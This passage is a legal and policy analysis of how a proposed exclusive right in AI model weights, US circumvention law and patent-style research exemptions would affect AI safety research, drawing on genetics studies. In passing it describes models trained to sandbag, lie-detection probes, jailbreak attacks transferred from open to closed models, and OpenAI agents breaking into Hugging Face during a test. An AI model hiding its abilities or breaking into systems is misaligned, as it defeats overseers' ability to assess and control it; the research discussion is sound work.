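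The refusal has little bearing on models stored on people's own devices. Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted model, and a researcher decrypts the file to inspect the weights. The statute expressly lists decrypting a work as a form of circumvention, so her legal position would depend on whether the file contains anything copyrighted and whether an exemption covers her. The Register did not have to consider this case because nobody submitted evidence about it.

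### The 2027 proceeding

For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need a full review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). That includes the exemption for good-faith security research, which might help the researcher with the encrypted app if she is looking for a security flaw.

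That exemption is much less useful for hosted models. It applies to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner or operator has authorised the work. A renewal cannot change its wording. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register to interpret "security flaw or vulnerability" as including biased or discriminatory outputs. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the exemption and partly because the limits on devices and authorisation would still have excluded most of this research.

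The Office also intends to renew two exemptions that let academics at non-profit institutions unlock films and books for text and data mining. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office confirmed researchers may use the exemption to compile training data for AI models. This helps people build a model from locked works but does not help them test someone else's model.

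Proposals for new or expanded exemptions fall into ten classes. Gayed, who writes for investors, mentions six of them, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games (two classes) and repair. None of these six concerns AI research, but the other four might, and readers can check them in the notice itself. Supporters must file evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Any exemption adopted would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so AI researchers who miss this round may have to wait three years for another.

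### Lawsuits by AI developers

Supporters of the 2023 petition named no AI developer that had sued a safety researcher, though such an example would have helped their case. The Register observed that they had no concrete example even of a threatening letter based on section 1201. Midjourney's new terms mentioned legal action in general, but she found no evidence that the company had threatened or pursued a section 1201 claim against Southen, who had openly returned after being banned.

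Longpre and colleagues cite no lawsuit by an AI company against a researcher. Their closest example is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its product to obtain evidence. OpenAI was defending itself, however, and the Times was looking for copies of its articles, not safety flaws. The accusation might worry a researcher whose methods resemble the newspaper's, but it is weak evidence that AI companies sue people for testing their models.

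A new right could harm research even though there were no lawsuits up to 2024. Researchers lost the section 1201 proceeding largely because the law probably did not forbid what they were doing. Liao's proposed right would forbid some tests unless its research exemption covered them. The two US bills are also broader than section 1201 in one respect, because they cover getting around contractual controls as well as technical ones. A foreign researcher who opened a second account after a ban, and used the answers to train a safety classifier, could be an attacker under either bill, even though the Register thought opening the account was not circumvention.

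## Evidence from other fields on whether exclusive rights deter research

The best measurements of how much legal control reduces research come from genetics, and the results are mixed. Scientists did noticeably less work on genes and mice when the owner controlled access to them, but patents on genes, which scientists could often ignore, had little measurable effect. A closed AI model is more like the controlled genes, and a downloadable one is more like the patented genes, although a new right over model weights could make that difference smaller.

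### Celera's gene data

In 1999 the private company Celera began sequencing the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project, which posted its data online within 24 hours for anyone to use. Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped sequencing. By 2003 the public project had, as expected, resequenced all the genes Celera had sequenced.

For those two years Celera controlled the remaining genes by contract. Anyone could view the data on its website or order a free DVD after agreeing not to commercialise or redistribute what they found. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish the results. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial use, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access.

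Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with other genes that scientists first sequenced in 2001:

| | Celera genes (1,682) | Other genes (2,851) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

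These gaps exaggerate Celera's effect, because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the difference in papers fell from 0.88 per gene to 0.33. She then followed the same genes over time and found that the number of papers on a gene rose once it became public.

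Her cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes came first. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but knowledge about the later group stayed roughly a year behind. Williams estimates the overall reduction in research and products at 20 to 30%. Some of that work may have moved to other genes, so the total loss to science could be smaller.

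The reduction is surprising because academics already had permission to use the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped for commercial applications, so they could not easily tell whether their work counted as non-commercial. Williams suggests these doubts as possible causes but does not measure their effect. An exemption for "research" that doesn't say what that includes could create similar doubts.

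### Gene patents

Williams's later work on patents, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams 2019), found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research and commercial investment. Sampat and Williams traced this later work for gene sequences claimed in US patent applications, and compared successful applications with unsuccessful ones. Comparing patented genes with all unpatented genes would have been misleading, because the patented ones had looked more valuable even before they were patented. They also used differences in leniency between patent examiners to estimate the effect.

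The most likely reason for the difference is that biologists could not get Celera's data without accepting its terms, whereas they could ignore a gene patent and carry on with their experiments. Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, points out that a patent owner has to find infringers and sue them, which is rarely worth the trouble when the infringer is a university laboratory. This explains the behaviour of academics better than that of companies, because companies are worth suing.

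Eisenberg drew partly on John Walsh, Wesley Cohen and Charlene Cho's survey of 414 biomedical researchers at American universities, government laboratories and non-profits. Only 5% regularly checked for patents that might cover their work. Thirty-two people, or 8%, thought they had recently used patented knowledge. Four of them had changed their approach and five had delayed their work by more than a month, but none had abandoned a line of research.

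In 2002 a US appeals court made clear in Madey v. Duke that academics had no general research exemption from patents. Only eight respondents had started checking for patents since then. This is probably the best evidence against the need for an exemption, because almost all the scientists carried on as before after learning that the law did not protect them.

Getting physical materials, such as cell lines, caused more trouble. About 19% of respondents said their latest request had been refused, and each year about one in 14 abandoned a project because another academic did not supply a requested material. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, conclude that when academics are shut out, the cause is usually secrecy or withheld materials, and rarely patents.

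People can ignore patents only while the owners do not try to enforce them. Eisenberg also describes a telephone survey of 132 directors of American laboratories that ran DNA tests. Patent or licence holders had contacted 65% of the laboratories about possible infringement. A quarter of the laboratories had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence, and 53% had decided not to develop one. Among those contacted, 71% of company laboratories said they had been unable to perform a test, compared with 24% of university laboratories.

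These figures are hard to reconcile with an average effect close to zero. A few aggressively enforced patents, such as those Myriad Genetics controlled on breast-cancer genes, could account for many of the answers without changing the average much. Other laboratories may also have developed the tests that these laboratories gave up.

### Cheaper access to engineered mice

DuPont controlled the patents on two important kinds of laboratory mouse. Oncomice, first made at Harvard, are prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch a gene on or off in one type of tissue. DuPont's terms for oncomice barred scientists from breeding or sharing them, required annual reports on their research and claimed rights in their future discoveries. Some scientists ignored the patent and made their own mice.

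In 1998 and 1999 DuPont reached agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The agreements let academics get the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

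*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment. It tracked citations to 2,171 articles describing new mice, on the assumption that scientists who use a mouse cite the article that introduced it. The agreements covered the mice in 130 of the articles, and the other articles served as a comparison group.

Aghion's lecture slides on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), report that annual citations to the affected articles rose by 30% relative to the others, although a caption on the same slide gives the figure as about 20%. Citations from senior authors who had not cited the article before rose by 38%, while the increase from those who had cited it was too small to distinguish from chance. The new research also covered more new topics. DuPont's terms therefore seem to have mostly kept out newcomers, who had less reason to pay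 for an experiment that might fail.

Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for oncomice. Before the agreements, scientists could not share Cre-lox mice without a costly licence, whereas the Jackson Laboratory was already distributing oncomice. Citations rose more for the mouse that was harder to get, which fits Eisenberg's explanation, but the comparison is weak because only 28 of the articles were about Cre-lox mice.

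DuPont kept its patents throughout. Its agreements with NIH gave scientists simple terms and a reliable supplier, whereas an exemption would only have let them make their own mice. The agreements did not cover industry-sponsored research, and Eisenberg describes continuing disputes over the remaining restrictions.

### What researchers' own accounts can show

Surveys are better at finding out what researchers do, such as whether they check for patents or ask for permission, than at counting research that never happened. Someone who doesn't know about a patent can't report being deterred by it, and someone who left the field may never receive the questionnaire. Results also depend on what the survey asks. Nobody in the Walsh survey had abandoned a line of research because of a patent, yet 10% rated "unreasonable terms" as highly important when explaining why they had not pursued a project.

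People are also unreliable about their own motives. Scientists who refused to share materials mostly cited the effort or the need to protect their own publications. But Walsh, Cohen and Cho's statistical analysis found that scientists with business interests refused more often, even though few had given commercial reasons. Scientists who asked for materials also reported about twice as many refusals as the people they asked did.

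The evidence on AI researchers is weaker. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations, which can show that some people are afraid but not how many. A useful survey would ask a random sample of AI researchers which projects they had dropped or changed, and whether the reason was a law, a contract or the risk of losing access.

### Applying the evidence to AI models

A closed model such as ChatGPT is similar to Celera's database, because nobody can use it without first accepting the owner's terms. OpenAI has more control than Celera had, because it can log every query and close an account halfway through a study, while Celera could not see what scientists did with a DVD once they had it. Researchers therefore can't quietly ignore OpenAI's terms. The genetics studies suggest that restrictions on closed models could prevent much research, though the 20 to 30% figure can't be applied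 directly to AI. But most of that effect would come from the company's control over access, which it already has and would keep under an exemption.

A student who runs Llama on her own computer is more like the biologist who ignores a gene patent. Even if Meta had an exclusive right in the weights, it would have to find her and decide that she was worth suing. Most academics would probably continue their research with or without an exemption. Companies that test models for money might stop, judging by how the DNA-testing laboratories responded to patents.

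The comparison with gene patents may understate the risk to research. An exclusive right would also apply to websites that host copies of the weights. If Meta had held a clear right in Llama's weights, it could probably have used takedown notices to get most hosts to remove the leaked copies, and researchers who relied on those copies would have had to ask Meta for access. An exemption that covered researchers but not the sites that host the weights would not solve this problem.

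Patent owners also had little to gain from suing university biologists, whose work seldom hurt them. A study showing that a chatbot gives instructions for making a bomb could hurt the chatbot's owner far more than a lost licence fee would. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group published reports critical of the platform, so AI companies might sue researchers too.

The effect of exclusive rights also depends on whether researchers can switch to another subject. A biologist barred from studying one gene could study another, and an interpretability researcher can often use an open model instead of a closed one. A red team has less choice, because testing Llama reveals little about whether ChatGPT's safeguards work. If OpenAI barred independent testers, the total amount of research might stay the same while ChatGPT went without independent testing.

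### Whether a secure right would encourage sharing

Stronger rights could also help researchers by making some companies more willing to publish their weights or let auditors inspect them. A company that relies on secrecy takes a risk whenever it lets an outsider see its weights. With an exclusive right, it could still sue people who copied the weights after a leak.

Celera's case offers some support for this argument. The company let anyone view its draft genome, but its contracts restricted redistribution so that it could keep charging drug companies. If it had been unable to impose those restrictions, it would probably have shown the data to far fewer people.

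The survey of biomedical researchers offers a more direct test of the argument that patents make owners comfortable with sharing. A patent on the requested material made no significant difference to whether scientists received it. This is weak evidence against the argument, since a patent that nobody enforces against universities may not reassure its owner much.

A related worry is that owners will create less if they have less control. Murray and colleagues found that cheaper access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, but their study does not show whether DuPont would have funded the original Harvard research if it had expected weaker control over the results. Cohen and Walsh wrote in 2008 that the empirical literature gave no sense of how important this incentive was.

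Meta published Llama's weights without a secure exclusive right, so companies do not always need one before they will share. Such a right would also do little to reassure a company that fears foreign thieves or misuse, and nothing to reassure one that fears embarrassing results. The argument that exclusive rights encourage sharing is more convincing for confidential audits, where the main worry is that an auditor will leak the weights and a competitor will use them. Even there, the law could bar the competitor from using leaked weights while still allowing researchers to test them. But if the research exemption were so broad that the competitor could also claim it, the owner would have little reason to give the auditor access.

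## Which research acts an exemption must cover

An exemption for "safety research" that doesn't specify what researchers may do could leave them as unsure as Celera's terms left some academics. Liao's exception is too narrow, because it names only reverse engineering and leaves out most other research acts.

The table assumes a broad law that creates an exclusive right in weights, like the one Liao proposes, and restricts training on model outputs, as the US bills would.

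| Research | Access it needs | Acts the law might forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation: measuring how a model responds to a set of test inputs | Black-box | High-volume querying; keeping and publishing the answers |
| Adversarial testing: trying to get past a model's safeguards | Black-box, though white-box access allows stronger tests | Querying against the owner's terms; training an attacking model; publishing the method |
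| Interpretability: reading a model's internal activations | White-box, or an interface that exposes the activations | Copying and running the weights; training small models on the activations |
| Interface security: checking whether an API leaks more than its owner intended | Black-box, sometimes with the probabilities behind each word | High-volume querying; recovering parameters; publishing them |
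| Fine-tuning tests: checking whether safety training survives further training | White-box, or a fine-tuning service | Copying and modifying weights; training on another model's outputs; sharing the modified copy |
| Reproduction: repeating a published study | The same version of the model, with the access the first team had | Keeping a copy after the owner withdraws the model; giving it to others; any other act in this table |

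### Querying in bulk

Behavioural evaluation takes many queries because rare failures only show up in large samples. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that rate limits on commercial models may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

Researchers also query models in bulk to analyse other evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an outside team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' work. The team spent roughly $400,000 in free credits over six days,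 and OpenAI raised its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. OpenAI had agreed to all of this, but an exemption for queries that "test" a model might not cover a researcher who did the same without permission, because she would be using the model to read transcripts rather than to test it.

Adversarial testing can also involve two models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-source model and then trying them on the closed ones. An exemption that let people copy a model's weights only to test that same model would exclude this work.

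Researchers who test an interface's security may break the law by finding a leak. Charnock and colleagues note that the word probabilities some interfaces return can reveal a model's size and architecture, and researchers have recovered part of a commercial model's parameters through its API. If the law forbids recovering parameters, the exemption has to cover security tests whether or not they recover any.

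### What black-box tests miss

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models generally had only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was inadequate, mainly because a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so finding no bad answers proves very little. The tester also can't tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters if someone later removes the filter.

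Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. She can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but however many pairs she checks, the next one might differ. With access to the internal activations, she can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, so it can't be adjusting its answers to them. This is much stronger evidence than matching answers, though it isn't proof, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

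*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access exposes fewer of the owner's secrets, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But the results are only representative if the owner is honest, because a company that recognises an auditor's account could give it different answers from those it gives customers.

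More recent evidence suggests that the value of white-box access depends on what an audit is trying to find out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. When the audit measured whether small classifiers treated two groups differently, white-box access helped little and extra queries helped much more, because the difference could be measured from the outputs.

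Access mattered far more when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's response to a different input, a kind of dishonesty that would undermine a black-box audit. An auditor who saw only the classifier's predictions did no better than chance, however many queries she made.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used one internal layer and 100 transcripts averaged 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 averaged by detectors that used 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers. Detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

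White-box access also gave disappointing results in a harder test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team tried to identify which of five models another team had trained to hide their abilities, a behaviour called sandbagging. Using transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activations, the auditors identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three normal models. The activations correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models but also produced false positives.

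The auditors did slightly better once they could train the models. Training on a single correct example of the task brought out a sandbagging model's full ability. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Five models are too few to show how reliable any of these methods is. Still, the most useful method required modifying the weights, which an exemption limited to inspecting a model would not allow.

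### Training and modifying models

Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors were probes, small networks trained on a larger model's activations or answers. The biggest had 30,000 parameters, compared with 70 billion in the Llama model it was used on. A law against training "another AI model" on a model's outputs could apply to probes unless the exemption covered them, even though nobody could use a probe as a substitute for Llama.

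Taylor and colleagues' auditors also needed correct examples to train on, so they used up to sixteen answers from a stronger commercial model, Claude Opus 4.1, which is distillation on a tiny scale. One of the study's authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so permission was probably not a problem. If a foreign university did the same against Anthropic's terms, its actions could meet the US bills' definition of an attack.

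Fine-tuning tests matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with such tests reported before release. Outside researchers have run some of the missing tests. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of which involve making a modified copy of the weights.

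These tests can also reveal weaknesses that matter in ordinary use. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks that the evaluators had held back. A company can therefore use fine-tuning to look for signs that its model is vulnerable to prompts nobody has tried yet.

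Other researchers may need the modified model to check the result. Taylor and colleagues published theirs, which was fairly safe because those models had learned to hide abilities. Publishing a model whose safeguards have been removed is riskier, though anyone with the original weights and a little money could often make one. A cautious exemption could let researchers share such a model with each other but not post it online.

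### Publishing the findings

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR had accepted OpenAI's right to redact non-public information, and it reported that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. But if a new law gave owners control over what people can extract from a model, owners could demand the same kind of redactions from researchers who had made no such agreement.

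An exemption should let researchers publish the outputs, activations and other extracts that readers need to check a finding. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who, unsure what they may publish, share sensitive results only with close contacts, which delays disclosure and makes the work harder to reproduce.

### Retired models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) identifies 172 biomedical papers that used the model, 57 of them published after its retirement. Readers could not repeat the experiments in those 57 papers through Anthropic's API, even on the day of publication.

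Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of them, the model's retirement date fell before publication or less than two years after it. Most of these papers used the models as tools. A safety researcher may care less about a model that nobody uses any more, but she would still need it to find out whether its replacement is safer or whether an alarming result was a mistake.

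Model retirement isn't the only obstacle to reproducing research, and may not be the biggest. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the published results. An exemption would not supply code that the original researchers didn't publish.

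For open-weight models, the remedy is to keep a copy. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a permanent repository alongside the paper. The exemption would have to let the repository copy, keep and distribute the weights, even after the owner withdrew the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) shows why a hosting service isn't enough. In August 2026, its authors could no longer query ten of the fifteen models it named. One was a version of Gemma 3, whose weights Google had published, so anyone who had saved them could still run it.

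Outsiders can save a closed model's answers but not its weights. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents two collections of machine-written text, which include samples taken from closed models while they were still available. It was too late to sample the original GPT-3, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever". Other people can use saved answers to check how a team scored them, but not to ask the model a new question.

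Research on a retired model requires the owner to keep it available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models limits research, and says the company has committed to preserving their weights. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it and others can request API access, which The Decoder describes as an exception to Anthropic's usual practice. Wolfrath and colleagues found only 70 papers that used Opus 3, fewer than half as many as used Sonnet 3.5. An exemption could not make Anthropic bring back Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic would have to do so voluntarily or be under a duty to supply access.

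Even if a model stays online, its owner can update it without telling anyone. Continued access therefore helps researchers reproduce results only if the owner also keeps the version fixed. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) suggests that every study of a closed model also include at least one open model that others can rerun.

### When an open-weight model is enough

Researchers can develop most new methods on open-weight models. Taylor and colleagues built their sandbagging models from Llama, and Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. An exemption from a right in weights would be valuable for this work because researchers can already get the weights and need only permission to copy, modify and keep them.

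An open model is sometimes the better choice for security work. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. This also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

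Open models are much weaker evidence about a particular closed system. Even among the four open models Goyal and colleagues tested, lie detectors that used only the text scored from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. A company that relied on the Gemma result to judge its own model could be badly wrong. A closed product may also have filters and hidden instructions that a downloaded substitute lacks.

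Someone investigating an incident usually needs the model that caused it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical outside investigator as seeing only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour. METR had more access because OpenAI shared the agents' raw reasoning, but METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents.

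Companies' unreleased models pose the same difficulty even before anything has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of leading systems as very limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR had to let each company withdraw silently until that company approved the use of its non-public information.

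## Patent and chip-design exemptions as models for drafting

Exemptions in patent and chip law let people experiment on, test or copy other people's inventions without permission, and a drafter could adapt some of their wording to model weights. The most useful are the European patent exemption for research on an invention and a US rule that lets engineers copy a chip's layout to analyse it. The US patent defence for experiments is much less useful because it no longer protects ordinary university research.

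### The US defence for experiments

Congress has never written a general research exemption into the patent statute. The research defence comes from Justice Joseph Story's opinion in Whittemore v. Cutter (1813). Story thought Congress could never have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments", or to check that it did what the patent described. By "philosophical" he meant roughly "scientific" in today's usage, according to FindLaw's *The Looming Crisis Over the Research Use Exception To Patent Infringement*. *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (Saunders, 2003) gives two typical examples of protected work: testing whether a device functions as claimed, and re-creating a process to observe its effects.

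Later judges read "philosophical" more literally. In Poppenhusen v. Falke (1861), a New York court described a protected experiment as one done to gratify a philosophical taste or curiosity, or for mere amusement, which fits a hobbyist better than a funded laboratory.

The physicist John Madey ran a laboratory at Duke University and owned two patents on free-electron laser technology covering some of the lab's equipment. After Duke removed him as director, he resigned, and the university kept using the equipment. When he sued, the trial court accepted Duke's defence that its use was experimental, partly because Duke's patent policy described the university's mission as teaching and research rather than commerce.

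The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, rejected this reasoning in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). According to UNCTAD's summary of the case, an act loses protection if it furthers the institution's "legitimate business" and is not solely for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry, whether or not the institution is seeking commercial gain. The court treated teaching and research as a university's business, and reasoned that even a project with no commercial prospects furthers that business by educating students, raising the university's standing and helping it attract grants and staff. On this view, a project that is typical of a university's research has a weaker claim to the defence than an unusual one.

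The Supreme Court asked the US government for its opinion, which the Department of Justice gave in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. In 2003, the Court declined to hear the case. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery (2002) reported that the defence "lives on" in a narrow form. That is technically true, but few professional researchers could use the defence.

If a statute protecting model weights exempted "experimental use" without defining it, US courts might well apply Madey. The exemption would then not cover an interpretability group at a university, because interpretability research is the group's job. A drafter can avoid this by describing the permitted research and stating that it remains exempt even if it furthers the researcher's business or profession.

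### Research on an invention and research with it

Whether European patent law exempts an experiment depends on what the experiment is about. Article 27(b) of the *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*, the treaty that created a patent court shared by most EU countries, exempts "acts done for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the patented invention". A chemist can therefore study how a patented compound works without the patent owner's permission, but needs permission to examine it through a patented microscope, because the experiment is not about the microscope.

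Article 27(a) separately exempts acts that are both private and non-commercial. Article 27(b) has no such condition, so companies can use it too. Germany's Federal Court of Justice read the equivalent German rule the same way in two cases in the 1990s. It allowed companies to run clinical trials that would reveal more about patented drugs, even though they hoped to profit from the results.

Duke might also have lost in Europe, to the extent that its scientists used the laser to study other things. But a physicist who took the laser apart to understand it would have had a good defence there and a poor one in the United States.

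The European distinction protects people who sell tools to scientists. If all research were exempt, a laboratory microscope maker's customers could all copy its microscopes for free. AI companies also sell to universities. An exemption for research on models would let a laboratory inspect Llama's activations to find out why it gives dangerous advice, but not use protected weights to write its code or analyse its survey data without paying. That seems a suitable limit for a new right in weights, since interpretability work doesn't replace a sale and using a model to write code does.

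Many safety projects involve more than one model, however. Applying the distinction to work from earlier sections produces some awkward results:

| Project | Studied | Used as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Llama's activations to see how it stores facts | Llama | None |
| Analysing transcripts from the July 2026 break-in | OpenAI's agents | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Developing an attack on an open model and trying it on GPT-4 | GPT-4 | The open model |
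| Training suspected sandbagging models on a stronger model's answers | The suspected models | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Building a classifier for dangerous medical advice | Dangerous advice from chatbots | The model that supplied the answers |
| Repeating a biomedical study that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 | A medical question | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |

A rule like Article 27(b) would exempt acts done to the models in the middle column, but the researcher would still need permission for acts done to the models in the last column. The researcher attacking GPT-4 could argue that she was also studying the open model's weaknesses. The Montreal laboratory building the classifier would have more trouble, because it wants the answers as training material and isn't trying to learn how the model works. Someone repeating the biomedical study would have the same problem, unless she was checking how reliably Sonnet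 3.5 answered medical questions.

It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover general research on neural networks. A student who uses Llama to investigate how language models store facts may have little interest in Llama itself. Its owner could compare her to a biologist who uses a patented mouse to study cancer, which is research with the mouse, not on it. The comparison is weak because Llama is an example of what she is studying, whereas the mouse is a tool for studying a disease. The exemption should settle the point by covering research on a model "or on AI models generally".

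Belgium and Switzerland have gone further in allowing research with a patented invention. Belgian patent law exempts scientific work "on and/or with" the invention. Copying that phrase into a law on weights would let any university run a commercial model for free for scientific work, which would be hard to justify to the model's owner. Switzerland instead entitles people who need a patented biotechnological invention as a research tool to a non-exclusive licence. A similar rule could help the Montreal laboratory. The laboratory would pay the owner for its 200,000 answers, but the owner could not refuse to let it train a safety classifier on them. Someone would have to set the price, and a small laboratory might not be able to afford a dispute about it.

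The word "experimental" causes a different problem, because it may not cover routine safety tests. In Monsanto v Stauffer (1985), a case about field trials of a weedkiller, the English Court of Appeal held that a trial to discover something unknown is an experiment, but a trial that only demonstrates to someone else, such as a regulator, that a product works is not. By that reasoning, a red team looking for new ways past a chatbot's safeguards is experimenting, but an auditor who runs a standard set of tests to certify the chatbot may not be. The exemption should therefore mention testing and evaluation as well as research.

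### Tests for a regulator

Patent law allows tests that regulators require through a regulatory-testing exemption, often called a Bolar exemption after a US company that lost a patent case because it had no such exemption. Bolar Pharmaceutical wanted to sell a generic version of Roche's sleeping pill Dalmane once Roche's patent expired in January 1984. Because approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take more than two years, Bolar imported five kilograms of the active ingredient in 1983 and began the tests that the FDA would require.

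Roche sued. The trial court found no infringement, but the Federal Circuit reversed in April 1984 in Roche v. Bolar because Bolar ran its tests for business reasons. Under the ruling, generic companies could not start testing until a patent expired, which in effect gave the owner another couple of years without competition.

Congress changed the law that September. Section 271(e)(1) of the patent statute now exempts making, using, selling or importing a patented invention "solely for uses reasonably related to the development and submission of information" under a federal law that regulates drugs. In return, the same Act let patent owners extend some patents by up to five years to make up for time lost waiting for approval.

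The wording covers more than generic drugs. In Eli Lilly v. Medtronic (1990), the Supreme Court applied it to tests of an implantable heart device, reasoning that the federal law regulating drugs also regulates medical devices.

In Merck v. Integra (2005), the Supreme Court considered how early in a project the exemption can apply. Merck KGaA, a German drug company, had paid scientists at the Scripps Research Institute to test peptides that might starve tumours by blocking the growth of blood vessels. Integra owned patents on related peptides and won $15 million from a jury. The Federal Circuit held that the exemption didn't apply because the scientists were still looking for a drug candidate and were not yet running clinical trials for the FDA.

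The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. Laboratory and animal tests can qualify, even if the company never submits the results or abandons the drug. The researcher needs a reasonable basis for believing that the compound may produce a particular effect in the body, and the research must be appropriate to include in an FDA submission if it succeeds. Basic research on a compound, with no particular drug in mind and no reasonable belief that the compound will have the intended effect, does not qualify.

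An evaluation for an AI regulator, like a drug trial, tests a protected product to give officials evidence about its safety. The Merck test would be useful here because a red team can't know beforehand whether it will find anything, and it should not lose its exemption because its results were disappointing or because it decided they were not worth submitting. A court could ask whether the results would have belonged in a report to the regulator if the tests had succeeded.

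The analogy is weaker in other respects. Bolar was testing a copy so that it could sell it later, whereas an AI evaluator usually tests the owner's own model and has nothing of its own to sell. The owner therefore loses no sales to evaluators, which makes an exemption for them easier to justify. Generic companies benefit mainly from being ready to sell as soon as the patent expires, but this would matter little for AI. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 after 16 months, so under a 10-year right a model would be obsolete long before anyone could lawfully copy it.

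A drug company also knows which agency will decide on its application and broadly what evidence it must supply. An outside researcher who tests a chatbot may have no formal procedure for submitting her results. An exemption that covered only information the law requires would mostly protect the company that made the model, which has little need of an exemption because it holds the right. A drafter could name the bodies that may receive results, including public safety institutes, and cover voluntary reports to them. Even then, the exemption would leave out most interpretability research, for the same reason that Merck leaves out basic research on a compound. It could therefore only supplement an exemption for research on models.

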